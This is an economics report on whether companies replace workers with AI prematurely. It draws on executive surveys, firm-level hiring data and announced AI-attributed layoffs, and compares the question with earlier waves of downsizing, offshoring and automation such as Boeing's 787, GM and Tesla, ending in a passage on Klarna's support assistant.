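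The managers who used AI at least several times a week rated replacement 0.39 points more likely than the others did, and ratings also rose with the number of AI applications a firm used. The frequent users may have learned from experience that AI works, or they may have been enthusiastic about it from the start. Half of the firms had 38 or fewer employees, so their managers probably knew the work better than the head of a large listed company would.

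### Why senior staff are more optimistic

In *Positional Technology*, Keum and Wang (2026) used Glassdoor reviews to compare how senior and junior employees write about AI. Their strictest comparison was between employees in the same occupation, firm and year. Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more positively, and connected it with strategy and productivity. Junior employees wrote about it more negatively and connected it with their skills and careers.

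Executives may not realise how much their view of AI differs from their employees' view. Keum and Wang cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were. In a Gallup survey, 21% of senior leaders reported substantial productivity gains from AI, compared with 13% of employees.

None of this shows which group is right. AI may help senior people more, and junior people who fear for their jobs have reason to see its faults. Keum and Wang also found that senior employees mentioned outsourcing and older kinds of automation more often, so the pattern isn't specific to AI or to how well it works.

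They explain the gap partly by power. Senior managers decide whether and how to use AI, and can use it both to improve their own work and to replace their subordinates' work. If people judge a technology more favorably when they stand to gain from it, this may be one way incentives lead to honest mistakes.

### What executives have seen so far

In a survey of executives that Yotzov and colleagues ran between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% reported that AI had not affected labour productivity at their firm over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Those three years began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had much AI to use, and the survey doesn't capture the effects of models released after it ended.

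The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. For a firm with 1,000 employees, that means seven fewer jobs, with reduced hiring accounting for all but two or three. US employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%, while US executives expected a 1.2% reduction.

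These forecasts exceed the results so far, but they aren't extreme enough to indicate widespread overconfidence, and they may prove too low given how quickly AI is improving. Only about 5% of firms expected AI to reduce their workforce by more than 5%, and these are the firms most at risk of cutting too early.

Another survey gives a better reason to suspect misjudgement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives over the same winter. The executives estimated that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025. But when Baslandze and colleagues calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI, it was only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

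Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay, because better or faster work takes time to bring in revenue. The executives' past forecasts of their own sales and costs had also been accurate. But a delay can still mislead a manager who cuts jobs based on the perceived gain. If a company believes its staff have become 1.8% more productive and cuts 1.8% of them, but the true gain is 0.8%, output falls by about 1%.

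Other managers risk adopting AI too late. More than 40% of the companies had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, most commonly because they thought the technology was too immature. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while small ones expected modest growth. S&P Global found in 2026 that large enterprises had moved towards AI-related job losses over the past year. This fits the incentive explanation, since hired managers run most large companies, but it may also be because large companies have more of the routine clerical work that AI can do.

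### What happened to staffing at companies that adopted AI

Actual employment figures are mixed. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, a presentation at a Bank of Finland conference, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used an AI model to search transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls for evidence that the companies were really using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had shown such evidence in two consecutive quarters, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had not adopted AI.

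Before ChatGPT appeared in the last quarter of 2022, adopters' revenue grew more slowly than that of matched companies, but their employment growth was not significantly different. Afterwards, the revenue gap closed, and adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched companies. At that rate, a company that would have increased its staff by 3% in a year increased it by about 2.3%.

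Rice and Guerrini read this as a shift towards replacing labour. But employment growth was already about 0.3 points lower in the earlier period, and chance could explain the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The slower hiring was also clearest at medium-sized companies and too small to measure at the largest. If these companies had generally cut too early, their revenue should have suffered, but it had not by the end of 2025. However, an average could hide many bad cuts, and some losses take years to appear.

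Rice and Guerrini warn that talking about AI is not the same as adopting it, and that a company may already have been planning to restructure when it began discussing AI. In that case, the slower hiring would partly reflect the planned restructuring, with AI serving as a pretext.

Payment records avoid the first problem, since a company can't exaggerate what it has paid. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines AI spending recorded by the payments company Ramp with Revelio Labs' workforce data, which come from online professional profiles. The sample of 21,559 US firms includes many that had not adopted AI. The paper defines heavy users as the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in the first three months, and compares them with firms that became heavy users later.

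Over the two years after adoption, heavy users of AI had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms, and 12% more entry-level staff. Customer service jobs were among those that grew. Lighter users showed no significant change. Wood (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Killing Jobs* that the extra hiring began only 6 to 12 months after adoption. A company that decided its staffing after one quarter would therefore have decided too soon.

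Heavy AI use may not have caused the hiring. Adopters were already larger, more technical and faster growing, and a firm that expects to expand may both buy more AI and hire more people. The gains were concentrated in the information sector. Ramp's customers also differ from the listed companies that Rice and Guerrini studied, so AI use could accompany faster hiring in one group and slower hiring in the other.

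Companies can use AI heavily without shrinking, and cutting jobs doesn't seem to be a reliable way to profit from AI. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies reported workforce reductions, but these reductions did not correlate with higher returns.

### When AI is the excuse

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs in the United States. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 (28%) of the 75,321 job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the total for the year so far to 142,393, about 21% of all announced cuts, and the total since 2023 to 214,218.

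Challenger counts announced cuts, some of which never happen, and doesn't check the reasons employers give for them. The number attributed to AI rose about sixteenfold in a month, from 1,265 in October, but AI's ability to do people's jobs did not improve that much. A few large announcements can produce such a jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led the states with 15,790. If much of this was Procter & Gamble's plan, many of the jobs will not be cut until close to 2030.

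The count can also be too low. A company that leaves vacancies unfilled has no cuts to announce, and one that replaces workers with AI may call it a reorganisation. Still, this year's total is about 0.09% of US payroll employment, which Wood puts at 159 million. An economist at the labour data company Lightcast said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data do not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. Young people may be an exception. Unemployment among new graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, thinks AI may be part of the reason.

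If AI is not doing the work, companies must have another reason for cutting jobs. AlphaSense suggests slower sales, changed priorities and earlier overhiring. Blaming AI lets a chief executive avoid admitting that the business is in trouble or that overhiring was a mistake, although investors may not believe the explanation.

Weak demand is a plausible reason for some of the recent cuts. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But employers blamed market and economic conditions for 25,107 of that month's announced cuts, more than they blamed on AI, so many companies evidently don't mind admitting that business is bad. Announced cuts for the year were also 41% lower than in 2025, while those attributed to AI were 160% higher, so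 a general slump can't explain that rise. The totals are consistent both with companies becoming more willing to name AI and with AI becoming able to do more of the work.

Overhiring is easier to check. If a company doubled its recruitment team during a boom and now halves it, the earlier hiring explains the cut, which may even be overdue. The cut isn't a premature replacement by AI, because the company didn't need the workers and nothing has replaced them.

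Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI. Ma found that some began laying people off before they invested, to free up money. AI is then the reason for the layoffs, even though it does none of the dismissed workers' tasks. A company that says this openly isn't AI washing, but it would be if it claimed that AI had taken over the work. Such a cut can still be a poor way to raise money. If the support company needs $6.0m for a new AI product and can borrow at 10%, the loan costs $0.6m a year in interest, much less than losing a support team it still needs. A company that has already borrowed heavily may be unable to borrow more.

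Layoff announcements often mix these reasons. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has AI agents that already displace workers in its finance department, according to Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*. But its finance chief said the aim of cutting 2,500 jobs, or 5% of the workforce, was "a leaner, faster, and more competitive organization." AI may explain some of those cuts, but not most of them.

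A company that uses AI as a pretext for layoffs can mislead its rivals. If it cuts 1,000 surplus jobs, credits AI and carries on without trouble, rivals may conclude that AI can do the work of 1,000 people and dismiss staff they need.

### Telling incentive, error and pretext apart

The three explanations predict different behaviour before and after a cut:

| | Incentive | Honest error | Pretext |
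|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Cuts come before a bonus date, a vesting date or a planned departure | Cuts follow impressive demonstrations and new AI models | Cuts follow weak sales, overhiring or heavy borrowing |
| Pilots | Managers avoid them or ignore bad results | Managers test easy cases, or see no need to test | Nobody tests AI on the jobs in question |
| Disclosure | The company reports the wage savings but not the failures | The company names the tasks and the AI, but is wrong about how well it works | The company talks about AI in general and can't name the tasks |
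| Who decides | Managers whose pay rises with early savings | Anyone far from the work, including owners | Top executives who set a savings target first and find the reason later |

Some of these signs are weak. The lack of a pilot fits all three explanations. So does a vague announcement, since even a company with good AI may not want rivals to know how it works. But a plan that doesn't specify which work will change looks much like ordinary cost-cutting, as Human Resources Director notes. Timing is more useful because vesting dates are usually fixed years ahead, while AI developers release new models on their own schedules. A cut just before a vesting date and months after the last major model release would be hard to explain as excitement about the technology.

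The clearest difference should appear in how managers respond when the AI turns out to work badly. Suppose the support company dismisses its agents in January and learns in March that the excess failure rate is 15%. Keeping the AI for the other nine months of the year costs the company $2.25m, so a manager who had made an honest mistake would start rebuilding the team at once. But if only a fifth of the failure costs appear in this year's accounts, those nine months add $2.25m to the profit that determines the manager's bonus. A manager who cares mainly about the bonus would wait until January. If AI was only a pretext for the cuts, there may be no AI to fail, and if the agents really were surplus, the company doesn't need to rehire them.

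Pride, like a bonus, can lead managers to delay correcting a failed replacement, because they don't like to admit mistakes. If managers with a bonus at stake wait longer than those without one, pride alone can't explain the delay. Owners who run their own firms are another useful comparison, because they bear the later costs themselves.

An executive may also have an incentive to blame AI for a cut that corrects years of overhiring, because doing so protects the reputation of whoever did the hiring. That is a reason to mislabel the cut, but not to make it too early, so evidence that a company misled people about AI doesn't show that executive pay caused it to replace workers prematurely.

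Outsiders can compare an announcement of job cuts with vesting dates, earlier hiring and later job adverts. To learn more, an investigator would need internal documents, starting with those that show when the company set its target for the cuts and when it first tested the AI on the affected work. If the target came first, the test results cannot have been the reason for it.

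## What happened in earlier waves of downsizing, offshoring and automation

Companies cut jobs to save money long before AI could do any of the work. They dismissed staff outright, moved work to outside suppliers or cheaper countries, and replaced workers with machines. Enough time has passed to examine what managers gained from those decisions, which costs they missed, how long those costs took to appear, and who reversed course.

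The most useful cases are the few in which somebody explained the danger beforehand, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong when it was made.

### Job cuts and later profits

Until the early 1980s, US companies that laid off workers in a slump often recalled them when business improved. Permanent cuts then became a common way to try to raise profits. *Financial Consequences of Employment-Change Decisions in Major U.S. Corporations* (Cascio, Young and Morris, 1997) examined 5,479 changes in employment at S&P 500 companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies that only cut jobs did not earn significantly more than the average for their industries, while those that also restructured their assets, for example by selling or closing plants, earned significantly more.

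One reading is that a company gains little by having fewer people do the same work in the same way. Replacing workers with AI changes how the work is done, so it may more closely resemble the successful restructurings if the AI is good enough.

Other studies disagree about what downsizing does to profits. *Causes and effects of employee downsizing* (Datta, Guthrie and colleagues, 2010) reviews the main ones. Some find that profits fall afterwards and others find no effect, though critics say that some of the studies ended before any benefits could appear. Companies can also become more productive without cutting jobs. *Downsizing and Productivity Growth* (Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger, 1996) found that US factories that raised both productivity and employment in the 1980s contributed almost as much to overall productivity growth as those that raised productivity while cutting jobs.

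The contradictions arise partly because failing companies cut more jobs. If a company's sales are collapsing, its profits may fall even after a sensible layoff, and comparing it with healthier companies will make the layoff look harmful. Layoffs can also look more helpful than they were, because companies often cut jobs after an unusually bad year and some would have recovered without the cuts.

### Resignations after a layoff

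Managers who plan a layoff can easily forget that other employees may leave too. In *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, Trevor and Nyberg (2008) compared downsizing with later resignations at organisations in several industries. They found that cutting 1% of the workforce led to a 31% increase in voluntary turnover the next year, according to *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company*. At a company with 1,000 employees, where 100 normally resign each year, dismissing 10 would therefore lead to about 31 more resignations.

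That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small cut, though some of those employees might have left a troubled company even without a layoff. i4cp's *Keep Layoffs from Killing Performance* (2009), citing the same university's research, reports that average turnover was 2.6 percentage points higher at companies that had cut as little as 0.5% of their staff than at companies that had cut nobody. It also points out that the best performers have the most opportunities elsewhere.

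Suppose the support company has another 1,000 employees and loses an extra 26 of them in this way. If recruiting and training each replacement costs $15,000, the resignations would cost the company $390,000 and lower the break-even failure rate from 9 to about 8.2 percentage points. If the company wanted to shrink further, the resignations would save it some severance, but it could not choose who left.

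Most of this cost would appear in the year after the layoff, too late to affect a bonus based on the year of the cut. Other employers may also incur costs. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, layoffs change how readily workers quit later jobs, which changes the pool of people nearly every organisation hires from.

The evidence on executive pay doesn't show whether rewards led executives to make these cuts, and studies of profits and resignations don't show how many of the jobs companies later refilled.

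### What companies missed when they moved work abroad

Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to a company's own office there or to an outside supplier. In the 2000s, companies offshored much of the work they now give to AI, including customer support, software development and routine administration.

In *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*, Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013) studied 531 offshoring projects at 183 US and European firms. They asked each firm what percentage of the work's cost it had expected to save and what percentage it had saved. On average, savings fell short of expectations by 6.7 percentage points. A shortfall of that size would cost the support company about $0.4m a year, compared with an expected saving of $4.5m.

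Most projects went reasonably well. About 52% saved as much as the firm had expected, 27% fell short by up to 10 percentage points, and 21% fell short by more than that. Even the least successful project saved a quarter of what was expected. Larsen and colleagues left out the few projects that saved more than expected, which makes the average shortfall look larger than it was.

The study attributes the shortfalls mainly to complexity. Two colleagues who share an office can settle an unusual case by talking about it. When one of their jobs moves abroad, the company may need written instructions, a formal handover and somebody to check the result, none of which appears in a comparison of wages. In a later article, Larsen adds that local wages sometimes rose more than firms expected, and that overseas operations needed more training and control.

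Firms' estimates were worse when they used their own offices abroad and had spread many services and employees across many countries, or when they used outside suppliers for a complex task. Complexity did less harm at firms that redesigned the whole process instead of just moving tasks, and there was some evidence that experience also helped. Together, the factors that Larsen and colleagues measured explained only about 13% of the variation in errors across the full sample.

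Savings from projects with outside suppliers fell short of expectations by 7.9 points, compared with 5.3 for projects in firms' own offices. The gap was larger because firms had expected more from suppliers, which saved them no less money than their own offices did. Sales pitches may partly explain the higher expectations, and companies that buy AI also hear many of them.

Firms also made larger errors when saving labour was a more important reason for the project. The shortfall grew by about one percentage point for each step up a five-point scale of importance. Managers under pressure to cut wages may have looked less carefully at other costs, but the study has no data on managers' pay, so it cannot show whether the errors came from bad incentives or honest optimism.

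Larsen and colleagues found much larger shortfalls in call centres than in other services after adjusting for how standardised and complex the work was. Without those adjustments, call centres did no worse than average, so the results don't show that customer support is especially risky to move.

Another limitation is that the average project was only about seven months old. If offshoring slowly weakened a firm's skills at home, few of these firms would have noticed yet. Firms reported smaller shortfalls on older projects, perhaps because they had solved their early problems, or because managers no longer remembered what they had expected.

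### Why Boeing gave up so much of its own work

Boeing's 787 Dreamliner is the best-documented case in which a performance measure may have encouraged managers to give up work too early. Boeing outsourced much of the plane's design as well as its manufacture, and suppliers' problems helped delay it by about three years.

In the late 1990s, Boeing had good reason to watch its costs more closely. *Boeing VS. Boeing* (Useem, 2000) describes factories so disorganised that the company shut two assembly lines for 25 days in 1997 and made its first annual loss in half a century. When Harry Stonecipher, then Boeing's president, visited a plant and asked how much money was tied up in a fuselage, nobody could answer.

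In 1999, Boeing's new finance chief began teaching managers about economic profit and return on assets. The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024), a former employee's recollection, describes training that year for everyone with a management job code. Instructors told them to base decisions on shareholder value and, above all, return on net assets (RONA). The employee wrote this 25 years later without the handouts, but Boeing told shareholders in its annual report for 2000 that it was "finding new ways to reduce assets." By October 2000, profit margins on passenger jets had risen from 4.2% to 8.9%, and the share price had risen 83% since March.

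Return on net assets (RONA) is a year's profit divided by the value of the assets a business uses, after deducting certain debts. A manager can raise it by earning more or by owning less. Suppose a division earns $200m on assets of $1,000m, so its RONA is 20%. It sells a factory worth $300m and buys the parts from a supplier instead, which lowers its profit by $50m. RONA rises to 21.4% ($150m / $700m), so the manager appears to have improved the business.

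If investors require a return of 10%, the $300m from the sale is worth only $30m a year to them, less than the $50m a year they gave up. RONA rises whenever a company sells assets that earn less than its average return, even if those assets earn more than investors could get elsewhere.

Economic profit, which is operating profit minus a charge for the capital the business uses, avoids this mistake. In the example, it falls from $100m ($200m − $100m) to $80m ($150m − $70m), so a manager with a bonus based on economic profit would keep the factory. But if the supplier's problems appear only in five years, a single year's economic profit won't reflect them either.

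### The warning from inside Boeing

L. J. Hart-Smith, one of Boeing's most senior engineers, warned colleagues of these dangers in February 2001, before the company had decided how to build the 787. In *Out-sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001), he argued that a company that outsources its work also outsources the profit on it. He had seen this happen at Douglas Aircraft, where suppliers made all the profits on the DC-10 airliner while Douglas paid for the cost overruns.

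Hart-Smith accepted that some outsourcing makes sense, for example when a supplier has better equipment. But he objected that Boeing's accounts hid the costs of outsourcing. Boeing would have to write more detailed specifications, transport large parts, send experts to help suppliers and fix parts that did not fit together. It would record these costs as general overhead and charge them to the work it still did itself.

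Suppose a factory makes ten parts and divides $10m of overhead equally among them, so each carries $1m. The company then outsources five. Overhead doesn't fall, and supervising the suppliers adds $2m, so each of the five remaining parts now carries $2.4m. They look too expensive to make in-house, though nothing about making them has changed, and the company may outsource them as well.

Hart-Smith also asked where Boeing would find people able to write good specifications once it had stopped making the parts. He proposed keeping enough manufacturing for future engineers to learn from. Rohde's later idea of capability debt describes much the same danger.

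The paper spread quickly through Boeing by email and on factory noticeboards, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Engineers and managers who heard the original lecture received it well, but a Deutsche Bank analyst called it "more of a rant than anything." In University at Buffalo's *U.S. Aerospace Sector Outsources its Own Innovations to Potential Foreign Competitors* (2004), two researchers outside the company also warned that Boeing was trading away its technical knowledge for financial support from overseas.

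Boeing's executives told The Seattle Times that they were continuing because partners would share the cost and risk of developing the plane, and because some foreign customers would buy only if their own countries' companies took part. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst interviewed in *A Wing and a Prayer* (Peterson, 2011), thought heavy outsourcing was the only way to get the plane built, because many of Boeing's leaders did not want to make such a large investment.

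### What the 787 cost and who took the work back

Boeing planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008. It announced the first delay in October 2007, more than six years after Hart-Smith's lecture, and by January 2011 it had announced seven. The Los Angeles Times article *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* reports that some parts did not fit together, some suppliers could not keep up, and some had passed their design work on to others. Boeing spent about $1bn in cash and credit to take over one struggling supplier's fuselage plant.

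Analysts estimated the extra cost at $12bn to $18bn, on top of the $5bn Boeing had planned to invest, according to a Seattle Times article that DelDah Capt (2011) reposted on a pilots' forum. Jim Albaugh, who by then ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told students that the company had spent far more recovering than it would have spent keeping key technologies closer to home.

Outsourcing doesn't account for all of that money. The 787 was the first airliner made largely of carbon composites, and a strike in 2008 delayed it further. Boeing also told Peterson that it had bought 65% of the 787's airframe from outside, about the same share as for the successful 777. In *Market Discipline for the Boeing 787*, Sorscher agrees that Boeing also outsourced much of the 777, but says that it invested heavily in bringing everyone involved in that plane into joint design and manufacturing teams.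 On the 787, Boeing gave suppliers more of the design work and supervised them less. Its main mistake may therefore have been to cut spending on coordination, rather than to outsource so much of the work.

Hart-Smith also warned Boeing managers that if they built the fuselage from large one-piece barrels, joining the barrels precisely would be very expensive. They ignored the warning and told him not to interfere. Boeing later put the cost of inspecting and fixing the joins on finished planes at $6.3bn, according to Gates's *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. The 787 has sold well but is unlikely ever to make a profit.

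Boeing took even longer to reverse an earlier sale. In 2005, it spun off the Kansas plant that became Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for the 737. After years of quality problems there, Boeing bought most of the company back in December 2025. The purchase brought in about 15,000 employees, according to Boeing (2025), and Hays Post (2025) describes it as a reversal of Boeing's longtime strategy of outsourcing major work.

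### How far incentives explain Boeing's decisions

The strongest evidence that a financial measure influenced Boeing comes from Albaugh, who told The Seattle Times that chasing RONA was part of what had led the company astray (quoted in Mike the Mad Biologist's *Boeing and the Myth of Beneficial Outsourcing*, 2011). He also called Hart-Smith's paper "pretty prescient." He was judging his predecessors' decisions with hindsight, but he was a senior Boeing executive when the company made them.

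Boeing's *2005 Compensation Arrangements for Named Executive Officers* (2005) does not mention return on net assets (RONA), though managers can pursue a measure without being paid for it. The document bases annual bonuses on economic profit, which includes a charge for capital, and allows the company to adjust for unusual items. This formula rewarded executives when suppliers paid for development. Albaugh later told students, "we asked our partners to make that investment."

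Top executives also held performance shares that paid out if Boeing's share price rose by at least 40% within five years. They received each part of the award as soon as the average price over 20 trading days reached the next target, from $74.49 for the first part to $106.42 for the full award. Boeing's shares traded above $100 in the summer of 2007, so executives still at the company could have collected more than half of the award before Boeing announced the first delay that October.

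These terms date from 2005, after Boeing had launched the plane, so they can't explain the original decision to outsource. They also don't prove that executives expected problems. Stonecipher resigned in March 2005, and Alan Mulally, who ran the commercial aircraft business when Boeing launched the 787, left for Ford in 2006. Both left before the costs became clear, but nothing suggests they planned it that way.

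Factory-floor incentives are easier to connect with what managers did. Gates (2024), in *Boeing's long fall, and how it might recover*, reports that factory managers' bonuses depended largely on meeting cost and schedule targets. Managers therefore avoided stopping the assembly line, and planes moved down it with jobs unfinished. Workers then had to do those jobs out of order, which took longer and caused more defects. A retired machinist told Gates that new managers needed about 18 months to learn how the factory worked, but that Boeing usually moved them on after a year or two. Managers who left that soon would rarely see what happened to the planes they had rushed.

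### Dell and JPMorgan Chase bring work back

Dell, the computer maker, reversed only part of its offshoring. It opened a support centre in Bangalore in 2001 and routed calls from US customers there. In November 2003, after complaints, it moved support for some of its business computers back to the United States. Larsen and colleagues attribute the decision to unexpected difficulties with cultural and geographic distance.

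Dell kept sending calls from home users to India, and in 2006 it announced plans to double its workforce there to 20,000. Offshoring had evidently been worthwhile for the company overall. It had misjudged one group of customers, who may have asked harder questions or been more important to keep. A company that replaces its support staff with AI can make the same correction by returning only some types of call to people, if it still employs people who can answer them.

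In December 2002, JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5bn contract for IBM to run much of its computing, and about 4,000 workers were due to move to IBM. The bank cancelled the contract in September 2004 and took the workers back. This reversal is often cited as a failure of outsourcing, but the reasons for it are less clear.

Two months earlier, the bank had merged with Bank One, whose executives preferred to run technology themselves. The merged bank was also larger, so it could spread the cost of its own computer systems over more business. The cancellation alone doesn't show whether the contract was a mistake from the start or suited the old bank but not the new one. It does show that new leaders may find it easier to reverse a decision, because they don't have to admit that they were wrong.

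### General Motors' robots and Tesla's conveyor belts

General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars on factories and equipment in the 1980s. Its chief executive, Roger Smith, hoped that robots would help it catch up with Japanese carmakers. But journalists reported that robots at a new plant in Hamtramck, Michigan, had painted each other instead of the cars.

Meanwhile, GM was running a much cheaper experiment in California. In 1984, it reopened a closed factory in Fremont as a joint venture with Toyota, called NUMMI. Toyota ran the factory with its own methods, many of the unionised workers GM had laid off, and much less automation than GM's newest plants. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that NUMMI needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and that NUMMI's cars had about a third as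 many defects.

Framingham was an old plant with few robots, so this comparison shows the value of Toyota's methods rather than the failure of automation. The same book's survey of assembly plants around the world provides better evidence on automation. Badly organised plants with advanced equipment added about as many technicians and support workers as they removed from the assembly line. A manager who counted only the assembly workers would have greatly overestimated the saving.

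Short-term bonuses probably do not explain GM's mistake. Robots cost a great deal at first and might save money only years later, so a manager who cared only about this year's profit would have bought fewer of them. Overconfidence is a better explanation, perhaps along with a wish to lead the world's most modern carmaker. GM could have learned from its successful pilot, NUMMI, within about two years, but it was slow to apply the lessons elsewhere.

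Tesla repeated part of GM's mistake three decades later, in the same Fremont factory. It planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week on a highly automated line by the end of 2017. The robots and conveyor belts did not work well enough, and Tesla missed the target by six months. In April 2018, Elon Musk, its chief executive, called the excessive automation a mistake and said it was his own. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors, gave more of the work to people and built an extra assembly line in a large tent.

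Musk owned about a fifth of Tesla, and his 2018 pay award consisted entirely of share options that depended on the company's value and results over as long as ten years. He therefore had strong reasons to avoid a costly mistake. He still made one, but corrected it within months. Everyone could see how many cars left the factory each week, and as a large owner he lost money for as long as the number stayed low.

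### So-so automation and the tax system

Automation can work as planned and still bring little benefit. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call technologies "so-so" if they displace workers but raise productivity only slightly. Their examples include automated customer service and self-checkout machines.

Automation displaces the people who used to do a task, but it also lowers costs, which can lead companies to expand and hire people for other tasks. A machine that is far cheaper or better than a worker saves enough money for this hiring to matter. If the machine is only slightly cheaper, workers still lose the task, but the savings create little demand for them elsewhere.

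The support company's AI would be so-so at an excess failure rate of 8%. All 100 agents would lose their jobs, and the company would gain only $0.5m a year, or $5,000 per job lost. At 1%, the company would cut the same 100 jobs but gain $4.0m a year.

So-so automation isn't necessarily premature. If the company knows that the rate will stay at 8%, and expects the yearly gain to cover severance in time, it would learn nothing by waiting and would only postpone the gain. But a small error in the estimate can turn such a small gain into a loss.

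Taxes can make so-so automation more common. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after a 2017 reform let companies deduct their cost sooner. They calculate that a better-balanced tax system would raise employment by about 4%.

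Suppose taxes make up a quarter of the support agents' $6.0m cost and 5% of the AI's $1.5m. Those taxes are a cost to the company, but for the country as a whole they only move money to the government. Without them, the agents cost $4.5m and the AI about $1.4m, so the country's saving is about $3.1m. The break-even failure rate falls from 9 to about 6 percentage points. At a rate of 8%, the company would gain from replacing its agents, but the country would use up more resources than it saved.

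The tax advantage may be smaller for AI than for robots. A company that buys AI as a monthly service deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages, so it benefits from faster deductions only indirectly, if at all. It still avoids payroll taxes on the workers it replaces.

Unlike a badly designed bonus, this incentive does not set managers against shareholders. An owner who runs the company and plans to keep it for life would respond to the tax in the same way, so changing executives' pay would not remove the incentive.

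### Incentives or hindsight

The cases differ in how well incentives explain them:

| Case | Managers' rewards | Time until problems were clear | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | Economic profit and share price, with pressure to raise RONA | More than six years after the first warning | Incentives contributed, along with overconfidence and a shortage of money for development |
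| Dell support calls | Not known | About two years | Honest error about some customers |
| JPMorgan Chase and IBM | Not known | Under two years to cancellation | New leaders and a larger bank |
| GM robots | Heavy spending hurt short-term profit | Soon after the plants opened | Overconfidence in the technology |
| Tesla Model 3 line | Large shareholding and long-term options | Less than a year | Honest error |

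Boeing is the only case here with a known financial pressure, a detailed warning and an executive's later admission that the pressure had mattered. Even this evidence doesn't prove that different pay would have changed the decision. For Dell and JPMorgan Chase, almost the only evidence that incentives were to blame is that the companies changed their minds.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and business schools study spectacular failures more than suppliers that deliver good parts on time for 20 years. Larsen and colleagues found that about half of offshoring projects met expectations, which is a better guide to the usual result than Boeing's experience.

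### What carries over to AI

Hart-Smith's point about hidden overhead applies to AI. If the support company keeps ten experienced agents to correct the AI's mistakes, it may record their wages as the cost of human support. The AI would then seem almost free, and the agents would seem very expensive per call because they would handle only the hardest calls. A manager relying on those figures might lay off the agents who kept the AI usable.

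His question about specifications applies here too. Somebody has to decide what a good answer to a customer looks like, write the AI's instructions and notice when they no longer fit the company's products. Human agents learn to do this by answering customers. If no employees answer customers any more, the company will eventually depend on its AI supplier to judge the supplier's own work.

Speed is a major difference between AI and these earlier waves. Boeing needed years to design a plane around its new suppliers, and GM had to build factories before it could fill them with robots. A company with a support desk may be able to switch from people to AI within weeks. This gives it less time to hear warnings, and many companies can make the same mistake at once. But the company can also test AI on a small share of its calls for very little money, while Boeing could hardly have tested its plan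 on a small scale.

AI also improves much faster than a 1980s robot or an inexperienced supplier did. Boeing spent years and billions of dollars fixing its early problems. A company whose AI fails too often may get a much better model within a year at little extra cost, but it will still need people who can tell whether the new model is better.

AI's failures can be harder to see than those in earlier waves. When two fuselage sections don't fit together, the assembly line stops. When Tesla's robots were too slow, managers could see it in the weekly count of finished cars. But when an AI system politely gives a customer a wrong answer, the call still counts as handled. The customer may not notice the error for months, or may leave without complaining.

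## AI replacements that were reversed, and some that were not

Arguments about replacing workers with AI too early often cite Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford, IBM, Salesforce and Block. Of the first four, only Commonwealth Bank clearly fired people, regretted it and hired them back, although popular accounts often say all four did. Klarna hired some people again but kept most of its savings, Ford may never have dismissed anyone because of AI, and the best-known story about IBM is false.

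Klarna's assistant, which dates from early 2024, was also about two years older than the models that persuaded Block's executives. Klarna's problems are therefore weak evidence about whether Block acted too soon.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In a February 2024 press release, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said its new customer-service assistant, built with OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40m to that year's profit.

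That is about $57,000 per agent's worth of work, close to the full cost of employing an agent in many countries. Klarna evidently did not expect extra failures to cost it much.

Most of the agents worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could reduce their number by ordering less work, and order more again if the assistant performed poorly. This made the decision much easier to undo than a layoff. Klarna also stopped most hiring, and its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it did not replace people who left.

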